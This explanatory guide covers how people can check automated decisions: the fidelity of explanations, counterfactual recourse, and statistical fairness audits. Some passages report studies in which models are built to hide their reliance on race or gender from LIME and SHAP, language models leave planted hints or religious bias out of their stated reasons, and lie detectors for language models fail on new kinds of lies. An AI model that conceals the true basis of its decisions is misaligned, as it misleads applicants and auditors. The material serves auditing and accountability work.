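Developers can build a model so that LIME and SHAP miss the feature it relies on and point to a harmless decoy. Rawal and colleagues repeated earlier experiments of this kind with credit and criminal justice models that secretly relied on gender or race. In nine of the ten experiments, LIME and SHAP ranked the hidden feature first in at most 5 percent of explanations. In the other, they still ranked a decoy first more often than the hidden feature. Rule of Thumb ranked the hidden feature first more than 89 percent of the time in every experiment, and every time in six of them.

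An institution's own SHAP chart is therefore weak evidence if the institution has something to hide. An auditor should also check the explanation against a sample of real decisions chosen by a regulator or court.

### When a language model explains its own decision

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that how faithfully language models explained their own answers depended heavily on the model and the task, so people could not generally trust these explanations. Later studies have measured this unfaithfulness in several ways.

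In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age but never gender. To score fidelity, the researchers measured how much each fact changed the answers and how often the explanations cited it, then calculated the correlation between the two.

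Other researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a truthful explanation of that answer should mention the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the hints that had changed their answers. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 percent of their final answers, so an applicant who receives only the final answer would miss most of them. The rates also depend on how researchers count acknowledgements, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave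 results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The omissions also occur without planted hints. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loan and university applications, changing one characteristic at a time. In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt as too high in one and acceptable in the other. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. Most of the unstated influences shifted approval rates by 2 to 6 percentage points, which is too small to notice in one person's case but could affect many people in a large programme.

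There is also evidence that these explanations contain real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what the model will decide in a similar case. Five other language models acted as observers. They saw one person's file and the model's answer, and predicted its answer for someone whose file differed in at most two facts, with and without the explanation. The measure is

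gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that an explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 80 to 84 percent is a gain of 20 percent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, though only by 2 to 4 percentage points.

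But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and its stated principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, its answer was to swerve.

These findings are compatible because an explanation can correctly report that debt and income mattered, which improves most predictions, and still omit the effect of religion. So a language model's account is useful for deciding what to test but is not enough to justify a refusal. Developers have since released stronger models, for which the rates may differ.

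Anyone with query access can test a stated reason by making the change that, according to the model's explanation, would reverse the decision, then running the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures fidelity this way. The tester should run both the original and the changed input several times, because the same input can produce different answers and explanations, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. If the model approves the original file in 2 of 20 runs and the changed file in 17 of 20, the reason probably mattered.

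The tester also needs a comparison with an irrelevant change. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose among possible quiz answers and say what was missing from a rejected one. In one experiment, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an unrelated sentence did, but two further experiments did not confirm this. An unrelated sentence also had more effect when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than to one the model had not mentioned. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were false because the supposedly missing fact was in the text. A claimant can find that kind of error by comparing the stated reason with the application form.

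### What each person can check

Someone with only a refusal letter can sometimes prove an explanation false, but can hardly ever prove it true. An advice centre with letters from many clients can learn more by using Mayne and colleagues' measure. A volunteer reads 40 clients' files and guesses each result, then guesses again after learning the reasons the institution gave to other clients. If correct guesses rise from 28 to 34, the reasons have halved the errors, from 12 to 6. If correct guesses do not rise, the reasons are probably false, incomplete or too vague to help.

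| Check | What it requires | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the stated facts with the applicant's own papers | The letter | The file may be wrong, even if the explanation is true to the model |
| Check whether the model uses the stated fact | A list of the model's variables | The reason is false, or the fact comes from a step outside the model |
| Use the reasons to predict other people's results | Several dozen files and letters | The reasons leave out something important |
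| Change the stated fact and run the file again | Query access | The fact matters only in combination, or not at all |
| Plant a known cause | A copy of the model and the explanation software | The explanation method misses real causes |
| Match the explanation to the model version that made the decision | The institution's logs | The explanation may describe a different model |

The last two checks are usually possible only for an auditor with the institution's cooperation or a legal order. Everyone else can ask the institution to run tests and put the results in writing:

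> Which method produced these reasons, which version of the model do they describe, and whom did you compare the applicant with? For each fact you gave as a reason, please replace the applicant's value with the comparison person's, first one at a time and then all together, and send us the model's score each time. How do you test whether your explanations are true to the model, how many real cases do you test, and how often do the explanations fail? If a language model wrote the reasons, how did you check them?

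The replacement test takes only three extra runs, and the institution can report the scores without revealing its code or weights. If the institution refuses, or the applicant doubts the scores, a regulator can ask to watch the three runs.

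## Telling a person what would change the decision

An explanation can be true to the model without showing a refused applicant what to do next. A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and says it would have offered the loan at £45,000. They hoped such explanations would help people understand a decision, dispute it or get a better one next time.

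### The nearest case with a different result

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an invented file that is as close as possible to the applicant's but gets the desired result. In Wachter and colleagues' method, it looks for the file x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real file, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The first part penalises files whose output misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the real file. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest this measure of distance:

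d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between people's values for feature k and the middle value. Dividing by it lets us compare a change in years with a change in money. Because the formula adds up the differences without squaring them, the search tends to change only a few features.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They calculated what changes would have given each student an average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distances, one student would have needed an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the measure above, the answers were realistic, and for Black students they included being white, which is evidence that the model's predictions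 for these students depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged would not show that a prediction was independent of race, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

A counterfactual describes how the result depends on facts about the applicant, so people can use it without understanding the model's weights. Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals with a gradient method, which normally requires access to the weights, but someone who can only query the model can also find them by repeatedly changing an applicant's file and noting when the result changes.

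### Which changes a person can make

The nearest counterfactual is often useless as advice. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 89 or more on this formula:

score = 2 × age + monthly income in thousands + months of regular saving + 0.5 × months in current job

A shop worker aged 24 earns 20,000 a month, has saved regularly for 6 months and has been in her job for 18 months. Her score is 48 + 20 + 6 + 9 = 83, so she needs six more points. The table lists the change in each feature that would be enough by itself.

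| Change | MAD among applicants | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years older | 10 years | 0.3 |
| 12 more months in her job | 20 months | 0.6 |
| 6,000 more income a month | 5,000 | 1.2 |
| 6 more months of regular saving | 4 months | 1.5 |

The nearest counterfactual is "If you were 27, we would have approved the loan", but she can't change her age. Staying in her job for another year would work, but it is slow. If her employer won't pay her more, she would have to change jobs to earn 26,000, which would reset her months in the job to zero and lower her score to 48 + 26 + 6 + 0 = 80. Saving is the best option, although it is the most distant. It is also quicker than it looks in the table, because she gains points for time in the job while she saves. After four months, she would have four more points for saving and two more for the job, for a total of 89.

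Changes like this, which a person can actually make and which would lead to a better decision, are called recourse. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define the search for it as

minimise cost(a; x), such that f(x + a) = approve and a is in A(x)

Here a is a set of changes, and A(x) contains only those feasible for this person. It excludes changes to age, and lets "has a degree" go from no to yes but not back. Ustun and colleagues measure how hard a change is by how far the person would have to move within the population. A score of 0.25 means that at least one feature has to change by 25 percentiles or more, for example from the middle of the income distribution to the top quarter. For linear models, their program can list several options or prove that no feasible change would work.

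Someone still has to check the list of feasible changes. One suggested change for a 28-year-old refused credit was to have one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. This would have affected the model's output, but no adviser should recommend paying late.

Developers' choices strongly affect how much recourse people have. In a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, certain people could never be approved under some of Ustun and colleagues' models because they had once defaulted. Replacing "has ever defaulted" with "has recently defaulted" would give them a way to be approved. In a second dataset, leaving people under 35 out of the training data raised the median difficulty of recourse for young adults, as the study measured it, from 0.14 to 0.66.

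Knock-on effects between features, like the one that lowered the shop worker's score after the job change, can also make recourse easier. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that requires salary + 5 × bank balance to reach 225,000 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 is 25,000 short. If nothing else changed, the salary would have to rise to 100,000. But if people save 30 percent of their salary, a raise of 10,000 is enough, because it also adds 3,000 to the balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

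Karimi and colleagues therefore look for the action that would change the decision with the least effort, counting its effects on other features, rather than for the most similar file with a different outcome. This requires a model of how the features affect one another, which Wachter and colleagues consider extremely difficult to build accurately and explain to the public. An applicant may be able to supply the missing knowledge in her own case. The shop worker, for example, knows that her employer won't pay her more, and an adviser can learn this by asking her.

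Wachter and colleagues also point out that treating features as independent is sensible when looking for mistakes in a file. For example, mistyping someone's income does not change their savings.

### When the rule changes before the person reapplies

The shop worker may save for four months and find that the lender now requires 90 points. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists the assumption that the model won't change among those that people easily overlook when they rely on such explanations.

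Advice can fail because too many people follow it. Suppose a lender has money for 100 loans and the hundredth-best applicant scores 89. If 30 refused applicants all raise their scores to 89, 130 people score at least 89, and the lender has to raise the cut-off. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes taking this rise into account when choosing who receives recommendations and what score they should aim for. In the experiments, personal targets could make the advice succeed more often, but following it took applicants more effort. A public agency would find it hard to justify advising only some of the people it refuses.

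A second problem arises when the lender retrains its model on people who followed the advice. If they started saving only to qualify, and repay no better than before, saving becomes a weaker sign of repayment and may earn fewer points. Under the strict standard in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), the updated model must accept everyone for whom the advice would have worked under the old one. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) instead trains a program to give advice that stays valid for a chosen period.

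One simpler protection is for the lender to add a margin to its advice. A fifth month of saving, for example, would take the shop worker to 90.5. Another, which Wachter and colleagues suggest, is for the institution to agree by contract to give the better decision to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set time. This seems fairer to applicants than a margin, because the institution decides when to change its model and can plan for the cost.

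### When a true reason leads to a second refusal

Even if the rule stays the same, someone can correct the stated problem and be refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States that has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. Gemma-4-12B, a small language model given the rules and the application, generated an explanation that mentioned only the excess assets. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the housing authority will refuse it again because of the home.

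The explanation was correct and cited the right regulation, so it would pass an ordinary fidelity test, but it lacked what Arunkumar calls recourse validity. An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites, with the request and all other facts unchanged, would turn the refusal into an approval.

A reason here is a set of facts that guarantees a refusal and contains no unnecessary facts. For example, a student may lose food assistance for being enrolled at least half-time without qualifying for an exemption. Those two facts form one reason, and changing either removes it. An explanation has recourse validity exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. The housing family's two reasons have no fact in common, so the explanation had to cite a changeable fact from each.

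Arunkumar tested this on seven rule systems. Four control access to computer systems, and three are simplified versions of the US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. For each system, the study drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with one. An exact program made the decisions, and 20 language models wrote 141,750 explanations of them. In six of the seven systems, no single correct reason was enough in at least 95 percent of the refusals with several reasons. In the seventh, all the reasons shared a fact.

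Checks of correctness were almost useless for finding the failures. On refusals with several reasons, they ranked valid explanations above invalid ones no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.48 or 0.49. Of 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37 percent would have left the person refused. Language models acting as judges did little better when Arunkumar asked them whether the reasons were correct, giving 84 to 89 percent of explanations one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the strongest judge, GPT-6 Luna, reached an AUC of 0.97, but the weakest reached only 0.67.

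Stronger models wrote more useful explanations. For refusals with several reasons, the share of explanations with recourse validity ranged from 23 to 70 percent for the small open models and from 92 to 99 percent for the five leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table gives the average shares by number of separate reasons.

| Separate reasons | Small models | Small models told to name every rule | Leading models | Facts that must change, on average |
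|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% | 4.5 |

Letting models reason before answering also helped, raising the scores of four open models from 40–77 percent to 89–99 percent. But they still needed access to the rules. Without them, Gemma-4-31B, the best open model, fell from 97 to 58 percent, and from 100 to 15 percent on public housing. An agency should therefore not ask a language model to explain a system whose rules the model cannot access.

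The simplest remedy was one sentence telling the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. It improved all 14 open models that had started below 90 percent, by 14 to 61 percentage points, although the explanations became longer and often cited more irrelevant facts. Asking what the person would need to change did not help the three small models that Arunkumar tested. Giving those models a complete list of reasons from the decision program raised their average to 95 percent. An institution that runs its own rules can produce such a list, and would then need a language model for little more than the wording.

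These percentages overstate how often the advice would succeed, because recourse validity counts any change to the cited facts, including changes not suggested in the explanation. Arunkumar also applied the changes exactly as the models described them. When 13 models wrote to the applicant, 37 to 95 percent of the explanations had recourse validity, but the advice worked in 8 to 56 percent of cases.

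Some applicants have no reasonable way to change the decision. This was true for 45 percent of the possible combinations of facts that give several reasons for refusal in food assistance, 70 percent in student aid and 86 percent in public housing. Arunkumar treated some facts, including citizenship, as fixed. The mix of combinations among real applicants may be very different.

All the cases were synthetic, and a language model extracted the cited facts from the explanations. Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels agreed with the model's extractions about recourse validity 95 percent of the time. Six language models simulated the readers by choosing which facts to change. Their choices addressed every reason in 1 to 4 percent of trials after they read one reason, and in 11 to 96 percent after they read all of them. Real applicants might do better, for instance by phoning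 the office to ask whether anything else is wrong.

The basic problem follows from the rules, so it does not depend on these simulations. It mainly affects systems with separate grounds for refusal, such as South Africa's database checks. In a points score like the shop worker's, a gain in one feature can make up for a weakness in another.

### Meeting the rule or disputing it

In the invented means test, a family lost the grant because a clerk had entered two children instead of three. The agency could truthfully tell the parents that they would have qualified if they had not owned a motorcycle. They might then sell it and get the grant, losing their transport even though they had qualified all along. If the agency instead told them that they would have qualified with three children, they would see the mistake at once.

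Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two uses of an explanation, recourse and contesting. Recourse is about a future decision, and it assumes that the past one was sound and that the institution and the applicant are cooperating. Contesting is about the past decision, and the two sides are opponents because the institution may prefer that nobody finds its error. Huang and Grote call a decision contestable if the person has information that supports a demand for the institution to revoke or review it. That information need only show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review but may not be enough to overturn the decision.

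The case for recourse is that people cannot plan their lives if they don't know how to get a loan or a job, and that several realistic options give them more freedom than one. Recourse also helps people who were correctly refused and would lose an appeal. The case for contesting is that recourse puts all the work on the applicant, which is unfair if the file is wrong or the rule is unlawful. An applicant who adapts to a bad rule also leaves it in place for everyone else.

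The two purposes usually require different counterfactuals. The shop worker could not act on "If you were 27", but if the law forbids the lender to consider age, that sentence is evidence she can use to contest the decision. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. A program that looks for the smallest change would report the experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even though it is not the smallest change.

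An institution that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can therefore withhold the damaging ones, a practice known as explanation hacking. It can also steer people. A lender may recommend regular saving because it wants more customers for its savings accounts, and a welfare agency could use its advice to push claimants towards the jobs or courses it prefers. Huang and Grote note that such advice may be paternalistic even when it seems to be in people's interest. Offering several different options reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the institution still chooses the options.

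Wachter and colleagues also expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions. Someone who learns that low income led to the refusal can check whether the lender recorded the right income, without going through thousands of other entries. Huang and Grote are more doubtful. They describe a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the error, but the bank might give her a different one. They argue that showing applicants their whole record and asking whether it is correct is easier and more reliable. For data errors, Huang and Grote seem clearly right, at least when the record is short enough to read.

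A correct record does not settle every dispute. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he ate meat, because it has learned that vegans often lack iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him, but he needs considerable medical knowledge to see this.

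Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, with help from a caseworker who knows the model and the field. The limit is necessary because answers to many queries could reveal private data or allow someone to copy the model. Caseworkers are expensive, and the knowledge they pass on could help people game the system. If money is short, an advice centre could collect its clients' most important questions and ask the institution to test them in one batch.

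### What a usable notice contains

Suppose the lender also requires a valid identity card, and the shop worker's has expired. It could write to her:

> We refused your application of 3 March because your identity card expired in January and your score was 83, below the 89 we require. Either reason is enough for a refusal, so you would need to resolve both. We calculated the score from your age (24), monthly income (20,000), regular saving (6 months) and time in your job (18 months). If any of this is wrong, you can send us proof, and we will correct it and decide again. You would qualify with a valid card and four more months of regular saving, as long as you stay in your job and your income does not fall. If you do this and reapply by 31 October, we will approve the same loan even if our scoring has changed. You can also dispute this decision without changing anything first, for example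 if you think we should not count your age. To do this, you would need to write to our complaints office by 2 April. A member of staff who can overturn the decision will review it.

The lender should list every independent reason, even if there are many. Official guidance on the US credit rules says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, but Arunkumar points out that a lender can follow this advice and still leave out a reason that leads to a second refusal. If space is short, the lender should at least state how many reasons there are and where to find the rest.

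Before sending the notice, the lender should run the changed file through its system to confirm that the advice works. The lender also has to state in the notice what must stay the same. Ustun and colleagues warn that people may follow a recommendation and still fail because they unknowingly changed something it did not mention, as the shop worker would if she moved to a better-paid job. If no feasible change would be enough, the lender should include that in the notice so the applicant doesn't spend months trying.

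The lender must record the terms of its promise to approve her by 31 October. It should also calculate the counterfactual on the day of the decision or, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, keep a copy of the model. Otherwise, nobody can later check whether the advice was right when the lender gave it.

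## Auditing decisions across groups from outside

The shop worker cannot learn from even a complete and honest refusal notice whether the lender turns away reliable young applicants more often than reliable older ones. Finding that out requires an audit, which compares many decisions.

An audit across groups cannot show whether a difference in error rates changed the decision about a particular person. Suppose a model wrongly excludes 40 of every 100 qualifying households in the villages and 30 of every 100 in town. At the town's error rate, 10 of the 40 excluded village households would have received help, but the rates don't show which 10. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) likewise argues that, in law, statistical evidence alone cannot establish that discrimination affected a particular decision.

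An auditor who can query the model can sometimes learn more by changing only a protected characteristic, such as sex, in each file and noting which results change. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes using such tests to choose cases for human review. Reviewing everyone in the disadvantaged group would waste effort on people whose result did not depend on the characteristic.

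### Fixing the question and the measure

The auditor should write down the question before seeing any results, because different measures can give opposite answers.

| Question | Measure | What the auditor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model select one group more often? | Selection rate | Decisions and each person's group |
| Does it turn away more people who qualify? | Exclusion error | Also who really qualifies |
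| Does it flag more people who did nothing wrong? | False positive rate | Also what an investigation of unflagged people would find |
| How often is a flag correct? | Precision | What investigators found in the flagged cases |

Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes an audit of a model that Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used to select parents for investigation among those claiming pay for days at home with a sick child. Among parents who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those with a Swedish background. This difference in false positive rates suggests that the model disadvantages people with a foreign background. Precision suggests the reverse, because flags on parents with a foreign background were 1.2 times as likely to be correct.

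This can happen whenever groups differ in how often they make mistakes. Suppose two groups have 1,000 claimants each, with 300 mistaken claims in the first and 100 in the second. In both groups, the model catches half the mistaken claims, and half its flags are correct. It then wrongly flags 150 of the 700 blameless claimants in the first group (21 percent) but only 50 of the 900 in the second (6 percent). Making these two rates equal would make the groups unequal on another measure, unless the model stopped making errors. The false positive rate or the exclusion error is usually the better choice for an advocate, because it counts the people the model harms by mistake.

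An institution that chooses its own fairness measure can choose a lenient one. In the first step of the Swedish agency's fairness procedure, a group fails only if its share of the selected cases is double or half its share of a random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Women could still pass if they made up half of all claimants and almost 80 percent of those investigated. When Lighthouse Reports applied the procedure to the Swedish data, only one group failed this step, and it passed the next.

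The auditor also has to check whether the model predicts the right thing. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs instead of their medical need. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A measure closer to need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. An auditor who only compared predicted with actual costs could have passed this model.

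### Choosing the groups to compare

Combining all of an institution's decisions can hide differences between groups. Suppose a lender approves 80 of 100 villagers and 60 of 100 townspeople for farm loans, but 30 of 100 villagers and 50 of 100 townspeople for home loans. The totals are equal, at 110 approvals from 200 applications for each group. But for home loans, the villagers' approval rate is 0.6 times that of townspeople. This would fail the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

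Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* reports on 4 million real applications to about 150 employers, all screened by one vendor's software. The combined recommendations passed the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers examined each position separately, they found that 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants had applied for positions that failed the rule for their group.

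Disparities can also occur at individual stages of a procedure without showing in its final results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up 51.5 percent of registered jobseekers and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when each stage was analyzed separately, there were five disparities. For example, women were shortlisted for mid-salary jobs at 0.786 times the rate of men. An auditor who has only final results should therefore ask how many people in each group entered and left every stage.

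Dividing the data further makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons where no real gap exists, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), the paper behind the Stanford HAI article, includes a position only if at least 30 applicants reported their race. It also reports results with a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. A small organisation can reduce this risk by choosing two or three comparisons in advance and labelling anything else it notices as a lead to check with new data.

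### Obtaining cases

Auditors can obtain cases by submitting matched test applications that differ in a single characteristic. In *Testing software for non-discrimination*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025) ran 7,680 searches on an Italian car insurance comparison site. The cheapest quote was a median of 125 euros higher for drivers born in Morocco than for otherwise identical drivers born in Milan. The median difference between women and men was zero.

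Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to the driver. Rondina and colleagues therefore randomised the order of the searches and included control pairs of identical searches. The cheapest quotes were within 5 euros of each other in 98 percent of the control pairs, but in practically none of the pairs comparing Morocco with Milan, so random price changes cannot explain the gap.

In the older tests of human employers, one matched pair of applications proves little, because an employer may answer the same application differently on two days. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) defines discrimination by an employer as a difference in the probability of a callback, and shows how to combine an employer's own responses with the pattern across many other employers. If software always gives the same answer to the same input, one pair is enough to show that a characteristic changed the result for that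 pair. Sending the pair again adds no information, so the auditor should use extra queries to test different profiles.

Matched tests work less well when the model does not receive the protected characteristic. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that many algorithms used for important decisions have no direct input for gender or race. Changing "female" to "male" then doesn't change the output, although the model may still disadvantage women through their work history.

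The auditor can instead compare real places or people, but then has to rule out other explanations. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) uses 31,382 car insurance quotes that ProPublica published for Illinois, all for an imaginary 30-year-old teacher with no accidents. The audit compares mostly non-white postcodes with others after adjusting for the state's figures on average insurance losses. The industry objected that these figures are an imperfect substitute for each insurer's own estimate of risk. That is a fair objection to a claim about why prices differ, but the same driver would still pay more in some postcodes than in others.

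Invented applications are rarely suitable for welfare systems, where they could count as fraud or take staff time from real claimants. An advocate can instead pool the decisions their clients have received. But refused applicants may be more likely to come forward, as in the village association example, so pooled decisions are better for finding a possible problem than for measuring it.

Official data avoid this problem if they cover everyone or a random sample. The Swedish agency refused for three years to give Lighthouse Reports even basic figures. But an independent supervisory body that had studied the model in 2018 released the underlying data under freedom-of-information law. An advocate can send the same request to every ombudsman, auditor or statistics office that may have a copy.

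In the Swedish data, the agency had chosen 1,047 of the 6,129 investigated cases at random, and the model had chosen the rest. Without the random cases, nobody could have estimated how often people make mistakes when the model does not flag them. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often as men. If half the sample were women and about 20 percent of each sex had made mistakes, the difference between their error rates would be uncertain by about 5 percentage points, so the sample rules out a large difference but not a small one.

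Auditing a grant raises a similar difficulty, because the agency usually doesn't find out which of the applicants it refused were eligible. The auditor has to check a random sample of applicants independently, for example through home visits, without telling the interviewers what the model decided.

### Estimating the gap and stating the uncertainty

Suppose the auditor has checked 100 qualifying households in the villages and 100 in town, and found exclusion errors of 40 and 30 percent. Another sample would give slightly different figures. The usual 95 percent margin for the difference is

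margin = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of households. The result is 1.96 × √(0.24/100 + 0.21/100) = 0.13, or 13 percentage points. The observed difference is 10 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 23 points, and the auditor cannot say that the model treats villages worse.

To reduce the margin to 5 points, the auditor needs about 690 households per group (1.96² × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.05²). The table's last column gives the chance that an audit of each size would produce an interval excluding zero if the true rates were 40 and 30 percent.

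| Qualifying households per group | Margin in points | Interval around a 10-point gap | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | −14 to 34 | 13% |
| 100 | 13 | −3 to 23 | 32% |
| 350 | 7 | 3 to 17 | 80% |
| 690 | 5 | 5 to 15 | 97% |

These numbers cover only people who qualify. If 60 percent of applicants do, the auditor has to check 1,150 applicants in each group to find 690. Adding people to the larger group hardly narrows the margin when the other group is small. With 50 qualifying village households and 1,000 in town, the margin is still 14 points. The formula also assumes that the auditor chose households independently. Interviewing 20 neighbouring households in each of five villages is cheaper, but neighbours often resemble one another, so those 100 households give less information than 100 scattered ones.

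Many audits are too small to detect the gaps they look for. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests medical risk models, estimates that an auditor needs roughly 8,000 patients per group to detect a 5-point gap reliably with its chosen measure, which counts only patients who had the outcome. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark was large enough. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

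In very small groups, only extreme results are informative. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates that if a model refuses half of all people, a group of 10 needs at least nine refusals before there is good evidence of a disadvantage, because eight or more refusals would occur by chance about 5.5 percent of the time.

A result that is not statistically significant does not prove the model is fair. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling a subgroup with such a result "unresolved" and reporting the raw gap, the interval, the number of people and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. In its simulations, the test detected a 15-point gap in about 9 percent of runs with five people in the subgroup and about 95 percent with 120. If someone suspects harm to a group too small to test, the paper advises looking at how the procedure works, which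 features it uses and what staff do in practice. For example, if a form has no field for a nomadic family's address, an advocate can establish the problem without statistics.

A pass or fail verdict can also change easily when the measured value is close to the permitted limit. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran audits of the same models under different numerical settings. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the limit of 5 percentage points changed, but none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did.

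The auditor of the means test could report:

> We checked 100 qualifying households in the villages and 100 in town. The model wrongly excluded 40 in the villages and 30 in town. The true gap could be anywhere from 3 points in the villages' favour to 23 points against them, so we do not know whether the model treats villages worse. Across both groups, it wrongly excluded 35 percent, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

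The last sentence may matter more than the comparison, because a model can be equally bad for everyone.

### Inviting a reply

Before publishing, the auditor should send the institution the method, the results and as much of the data as privacy allows, and set a deadline for its response. The most useful thing to ask the institution is whether the audit left out a legitimate factor that would explain the gap. If the institution says it did, it should supply the data on that factor or run the analysis itself while a regulator observes. The Illinois insurers, for instance, could resolve their objection by disclosing their risk estimates for each postcode.

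The Swedish agency did not dispute Lighthouse Reports' findings or the design of the analysis. It argued that being wrongly selected for investigation does not disadvantage a parent, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But according to Lighthouse Reports, investigations can leave people without benefits they are entitled to, so an unequal selection rate can do harm even if every final decision is correct.

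### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor negotiating with an institution can ask for more cases, for scores as well as decisions, or for access to the model's internals. In the simulations by Goyal and colleagues described earlier, more queries helped most with measuring a gap between groups, while final predictions alone were useless for detecting false answers.

A "yes" looks the same whichever file it came from, so the auditor could recognise a false one only by already knowing how the model would respond. Access to the raw score raised the AUC for detecting false answers from about 0.50 to 0.58 on average. Access to the last hidden layer added 0.06 and the first another 0.05, bringing the AUC to roughly 0.7. Even an auditor with extensive access would therefore miss many false answers.

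Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the detectors reached an average AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. An auditor shouldn't assume that a detector that passed one test will work on a different form of dishonesty.

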